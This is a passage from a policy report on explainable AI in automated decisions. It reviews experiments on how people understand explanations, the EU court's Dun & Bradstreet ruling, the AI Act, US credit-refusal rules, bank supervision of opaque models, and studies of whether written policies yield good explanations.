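Participants who used the rules could see the reasoning, but their advice also came from a different kind of system, which may have made different mistakes. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the explanation. It is most relevant to officials choosing between the two kinds of system. They should not assume that a human reviewer will catch the system's errors, even an experienced one who can read the rules.

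### HR managers who felt better informed

*Explained, yet misunderstood* tested comprehension across three formats, whereas the other experiments measured trust or decisions. Kalff and Simbeck showed 410 HR managers in Germany a screen that ranked three job applicants. They based the design on a real vendor's advertisement, in which the top candidate had a much lower "skill match" than those ranked below, with no explanation.

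Everyone first saw the screen without explanations. They then saw a second version with one of three additions, chosen at random:

- **Important features** named the factors that mattered for each applicant, such as expected salary and work experience, without weights.
- **"What if?"** gave counterfactuals, such as that an applicant would rank higher if he expected less than €53,000.
- **Ranking criteria** stated what the model looked for in general, such as more than five years of experience.

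Managers rated the screen 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness with each of the three. When the researchers grouped the managers by self-rated knowledge of AI, the increases were significant only in the medium and high groups.

To test understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked whether five statements about the screen were true, with the options "yes", "no" and "you can't tell". Guessing at random would give about 1.7 correct answers. The table shows the average number correct before and after the explanation was added. Asterisks mark significant changes.

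| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Important features | "What if?" | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.73 → 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20* |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35* | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Showing the ranking criteria lowered scores in every group, although this format comes closest to the global explanation that someone approving a system might ask for. Only managers who rated their AI knowledge as high and saw the important features improved significantly. They started with an average of 1.98 correct answers, the lowest starting score in the table, while the other two high-knowledge groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same screen. Unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test, so chance may explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it, because their final score of 3.35 is the highest in the table.

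The explained version always came second, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the scores. These effects should have been similar for all three formats, so they can't easily explain why the results differed so much between formats.

When the screen showed no explanations, managers who rated their own AI knowledge highly scored lower than the other managers in all three columns. Kalff and Simbeck suspect that these managers were overconfident. An agency that chooses its reviewers by asking who feels comfortable with AI could end up with less suitable people.

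Like these managers, officials who approve systems may have to judge software from a vendor's summary screen without technical training. But the managers were judging a ranking of three invented applicants, not deciding whether an organisation should buy the software. The experiment suggests that officials may say a demonstration was clear without having understood it, as members of the public often did in the experiments described earlier.

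### What a single explanation can't tell a policy maker

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a model that helps a city find homes with lead hazards. Suppose 5% of all homes have a hazard, and 30% of the homes on the model's list do. If inspectors can visit 200 homes, they would find about 10 hazards by choosing homes at random and about 60 by using the list. With the list, they would still find no hazard in about 140 of the 200 homes.

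A faithful explanation for each of the 200 homes might mention the building's age and a hazard next door. The explanations for the 140 homes without a hazard would be of the same kind as those for the other 60. Reading them all would not reveal how often the model is wrong, because explanations describe only the model, and its error rate depends on what inspectors find in the homes. Even a perfect global explanation would not reveal it.

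Even an error rate can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. If 500 of a city's 10,000 homes have hazards, a model that declared every home safe would be 95% accurate but would never find a hazard. The city needs to know how many hazards inspectors find in the homes they have time to visit. Amarasinghe and colleagues give two real examples of limited capacity: a mental health team that could reach only 200 people at a time and a housing team that could inspect about 300 buildings a month.

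They also warn that conditions change over time. If developers divide older and newer records at random between training and testing, the model may learn from events that come after those it has to predict. An official should therefore ask for test results on data from a later period than the training data.

Differences between groups are just as invisible in single explanations. Suppose the invented lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two towns:

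| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, refused | 80 (10%) | 240 (30%) |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, approved | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

A reliable borrower is three times as likely to be refused in Southtown. This might be because the hospital there sends even small unpaid bills to debt collectors, so many people who would repay a loan have a debt-collection account. The lender's formula doesn't use the applicant's town, so a faithful explanation of a refusal wouldn't mention the town. Even if every letter were correct and complete, a policy maker who read them all one by one would not learn that the debt-collection rule works badly in Southtown.

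The lender might not know this either, because it never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway. So a regulator who asks for error rates should also ask how the lender estimated them.

The figures should cover the final decisions as well as the model's outputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues treat the model and the official who acts on it as a single decision maker. In the employment experiment, counsellors introduced errors when they changed the model's ratings, and a report on the model alone would have missed them. To detect such errors, an agency has to record the model's recommendation, the official's decision and the outcome across many cases.

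There appears to be no published test of how best to present such figures to policy makers, whether in a written briefing, a table or an interactive tool that lets them change a case or a cut-off and see the result. It would not be difficult to run one. An agency could give two versions of a briefing to different groups of officials and ask each group questions with known answers:

- If inspectors visit the next 200 homes on the list, about how many visits will find nothing?
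- Is a person who would repay more likely to be refused in one town than in the other?
- Does the briefing show why?

If a briefing contained only the table of the two towns, the right answer to the last question would be no. Officials who blamed the people of Southtown, or assumed that the model used residents' addresses, would be concluding more than the figures show.

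## What do laws and regulators require, and can these methods supply it?

Most laws on automated decisions define an explanation by what it should do for the person who receives it. They don't prescribe methods such as SHAP, heatmaps or counterfactuals, or set a minimum level of faithfulness. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide whether a given explanation is good enough, often only after somebody complains.

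### A refused phone contract in Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman called CK in the judgment. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

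One Austrian court found this insufficient. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked an expert what the firm had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she was assigned for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

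On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a firm uses people's data to reach an automated result, such as a credit profile, they can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let them understand which of their data the firm used. The firm must provide it even if its system is complex.

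The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The experiments described earlier support this. When Xuan and colleagues showed people a complete, simple model, the participants did no better than guessing on a statement whose truth could be determined from the model.

The court also suggested that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court left the decision to the Austrian judges and did not endorse counterfactuals in general.

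Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets exempted it from telling CK more. The EU court ruled that a firm that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

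The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model. But the judgment sets no test for whether an explanation matches, and CK could not have detected a mismatch from the firm's explanation alone. An authority that sees the formula could check the explanation against it, but for a large neural network, the authority would face all the problems of measuring faithfulness described earlier.

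The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that calculating a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This can split the explanation between two firms. If an agency calculated the invented applicant's score of 30 and a lender applied the cut-off of 60, the agency might explain the score correctly without mentioning why it led to a refusal.

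### When does Article 86 of the EU AI Act apply?

Article 86 covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR right because a person made them with the help of AI. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right.

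It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so read literally, it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the chapter with the postponed duties, so it may not cover any systems yet. Until a court or an official text settles this, a refused applicant can count on Article 86 only from 2 December 2027.

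### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US requirement to give reasons is much older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The lender must state the principal reasons, but according to the official commentary it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

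The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed how this duty applies to complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As the law firm Krieg DeVault puts it, a lender can't justify breaking the rules by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

The agency withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It withdrew 67 documents that day, saying nobody should enforce them while it reviewed its guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals may not be final. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law it interpreted, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, but they no longer have an official statement of how that duty applies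 to models they can't easily explain.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself in April 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The rule was due to take effect on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*. The duty to give reasons therefore appears unchanged as of late 2026.

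One of the three changes matters for what explanations can reveal. Regulation B no longer treats a neutral lending rule as discrimination just because it harms one protected group more than others. Using a neutral factor now breaks the regulation only if the lender intends it as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race. Suppose most people in Southtown, the invented town where reliable borrowers were refused three times as often, belonged to one ethnic group. The figures alone would no longer establish a breach, and a letter about one refusal would not reveal the lender's intention.

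PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as stand-ins that make lending unfair. It adds that an applicant's rights after a refusal depend partly on how the lender obtained her rental history.

Some states are adding their own requirements. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

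### What the legal phrases mean for one refusal

The table applies each requirement to the refused applicant. The judgements in it are mine, since no court has ruled on an invented lender.

| Requirement | Explanation that would probably satisfy it | Explanation that would mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| "Principal reasons" (US) | Her income and her debt-collection account | Only the account, because it has the largest SHAP weight |
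| "The procedure and principles actually applied" (GDPR) | The three facts used, the two conditions for approval, and the fact that card use made no difference | A LIME surrogate presented as the lender's own rule |
| Information that lets her contest the decision (GDPR) | The data recorded about her, where they came from, and the rule | A confident account of the rule that leaves out the data |
| The "role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision (AI Act) | The score, the cut-off, whether the loan officer could overrule them, and the two reasons | A letter saying that a loan officer decided, if he always follows the score |

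The US commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons: comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or comparing her with all applicants. With the SHAP weights worked out earlier, either comparison would put both her income and her debt-collection account in the letter.

Even a letter with both reasons can mislead her, because the duty to state principal reasons doesn't require a US lender to say that she needs to fix both. The lender can tell her this by adding a counterfactual.

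A surrogate is a poor fit for the phrase "the procedure actually applied" because it is a different procedure that produces similar scores. For example, the LIME formula fitted to all eight kinds of applicant approved one kind that the lender refuses.

A counterfactual avoids this error because the lender can run the changed application through the real model. But by itself it doesn't meet the court's demand that she understand which of her data the lender used. Her counterfactual would change her income and debt record but leave out her card use, which the lender also scored. The lender could solve this by listing all three facts beside the counterfactual. For a neural network that uses hundreds of facts, such a list would be hard to keep concise.

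If a language model made the decision, its own written explanation would be the riskiest one to use, because the lender couldn't honestly say that it describes the procedure applied without testing it first.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which the court says they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. If the debt-collection account belongs to somebody else, the applicant needs to see that it is in the lender's data. A separate part of the same GDPR article gives her access to those data, and Colorado's law will require something similar.

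Contesting the rule itself is harder. In the FCA experiment described earlier, showing people how the algorithm weighed its features made them less likely to challenge flawed logic. An explanation can therefore meet the court's requirement to describe the procedure and still discourage the challenges that requirement is meant to enable. Regulators who write guidance on the ruling should test for this effect before recommending a format.

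### What bank supervisors could do about models nobody can explain

Financial supervisors want explanations for a different reason. They need to know whether a bank understands the models it relies on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose views are their own and not those of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed five countries' guidelines on managing the risks of models. Many of the guidelines don't mention explainability but imply a need for it, for example by requiring banks to document a model's logic and have independent staff check whether it is sound.

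The paper finds largely the same limits in SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as those described earlier. Explanations can be unfaithful, unstable, or plausible but misleading, and there is no universally accepted way to measure whether they are correct or complete. It also warns against treating a language model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

Guidelines differ on what a bank should do when it buys a model it can't inspect. The US guidance lets the bank rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changes and on comparisons with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter, requiring a bank to treat any bought model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose.

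Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest basing the standard of explanation on the risk of each use. Regulators could require banks to use several explanation methods, since one may not be informative enough for a complex model. They could also require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under varied conditions.

Their more controversial proposal is to let banks use some models that fail the standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and the gap in explainability would have to be limited. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as:

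- frequent tests of whether the outputs stay stable, including tests by outsiders
- continuous monitoring, stricter control of data and more human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it proves faulty.

When banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, supervisors could allow the models only for certain kinds of risk. They could also set a stricter minimum for that capital, whatever the model's result.

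The argument for this exception is that banning a better model could make a bank worse at managing its risks. The safeguards test what a model does, which supervisors can often measure more reliably than the faithfulness of an explanation. Human oversight is the weakest safeguard, because people in the experiments described earlier often missed wrong outputs even when they had an explanation. Supervisors would also need staff who can judge the banks' evidence, and according to the paper, training them is likely to be difficult.

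If a supervisor made an exception and let a bank use a model it can't fully explain, applicants would keep their rights. The bank could still owe a refused customer specific reasons in the US or an account of the procedure in the EU. The paper suggests that a counterfactual may suit customers better than technical detail. For example, the bank could tell a customer that it would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower.

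### Can a written policy produce good explanations?

Lawmakers could write more detailed requirements. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-week attempt to write such requirements. One undergraduate with a background in sociology and policy drafted a new policy each week for seven weeks. Another, who studied computer science, tried to comply with each policy, and sometimes deliberately wrote a bad explanation that still met its terms. Doctoral students and professors advised them.

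The first drafts were vague. One called for developers to state the "confidence" of each output, which could have meant the model's own probability, its accuracy or a score from the explanation tool. A later draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, to stop companies from overwhelming readers with text. The computer science student couldn't fit enough information into three lines, and the team dropped the limit.

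By the seventh week, the drafts specified who each explanation was for and what it should achieve. The team had also realised that they needed a study with people to show whether readers understood an explanation, because technical evidence such as SHAP charts and accuracy figures couldn't show this. The researchers were optimistic that useful policies were possible within about two months, but they based this on one team's agreement on its own drafts. The final-week draft they published didn't require proof that explanations worked.

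Several of the same researchers then tested whether developers could follow such a policy, in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025). They gave 194 participants a model for an invented device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Each participant had to explain both the device in general and individual results, a task designed to take about eight hours. The participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers.

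In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy at random. The policy stated general requirements in a single sentence, either alone or with a detailed list. It also gave one of two purposes (preserving people's dignity or helping people and AI work together) or none. The students had to assess their own compliance, but the assessment didn't affect their grades.

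The stated purpose made no detectable difference, and the amount of detail made little difference. Of the explanations of individual results, 98% marked areas of the eye photograph, mostly with tools taught on the course. They often didn't say what the marks meant. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Students often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed.

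*The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), an early report on this experiment, reports that 58% of students with the short policy claimed that their explanations served their purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one. Only the long policy called for evidence of this. A regulator that relies on companies to certify their own explanations could get similarly unreliable answers.

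In the second experiment, another 70 students got the detailed policy, and this time compliance counted towards their grades. The instructions also said that the general explanation was for nurses or volunteers and the individual one for patients. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20% reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

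The explanations remained hard to understand. The researchers judged that 86% of the explanations for patients required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 88% in the first experiment. Across both experiments, only four explanations for patients met the reading level set by the policy, that of an American eighth-grader (aged about 13 or 14). The only significant improvement in quality was that more explanations covered the device's practical use, such as its limitations and what to do next, instead of describing only the model.

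A few students did much better. One told the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and advised seeing an eye specialist urgently. At least some students could therefore do the task in the time available.

The second group came from a later semester, so the comparison isn't a randomised test of enforcement. But compliance didn't rise for one requirement that the second policy left out, which suggests that enforcement caused at least some of the improvements. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and didn't show them to patients or nurses. The students also had no help from designers, medical experts or lawyers, which a company making medical devices might have. The results are strong evidence against only giving developers a list of requirements, but weaker evidence about regulation backed by training and inspections.

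Nahar and colleagues recommend that policy makers give developers concrete techniques, such as interviewing users, and specify what counts as adequate evidence of compliance. The second seems more urgent, because developers under the detailed policy were already asked to prove that their explanations were effective and mostly offered unsupported claims. A regulator could require companies to test their explanations on people like the intended readers and submit the questions, the number of people tested and the share who answered correctly.
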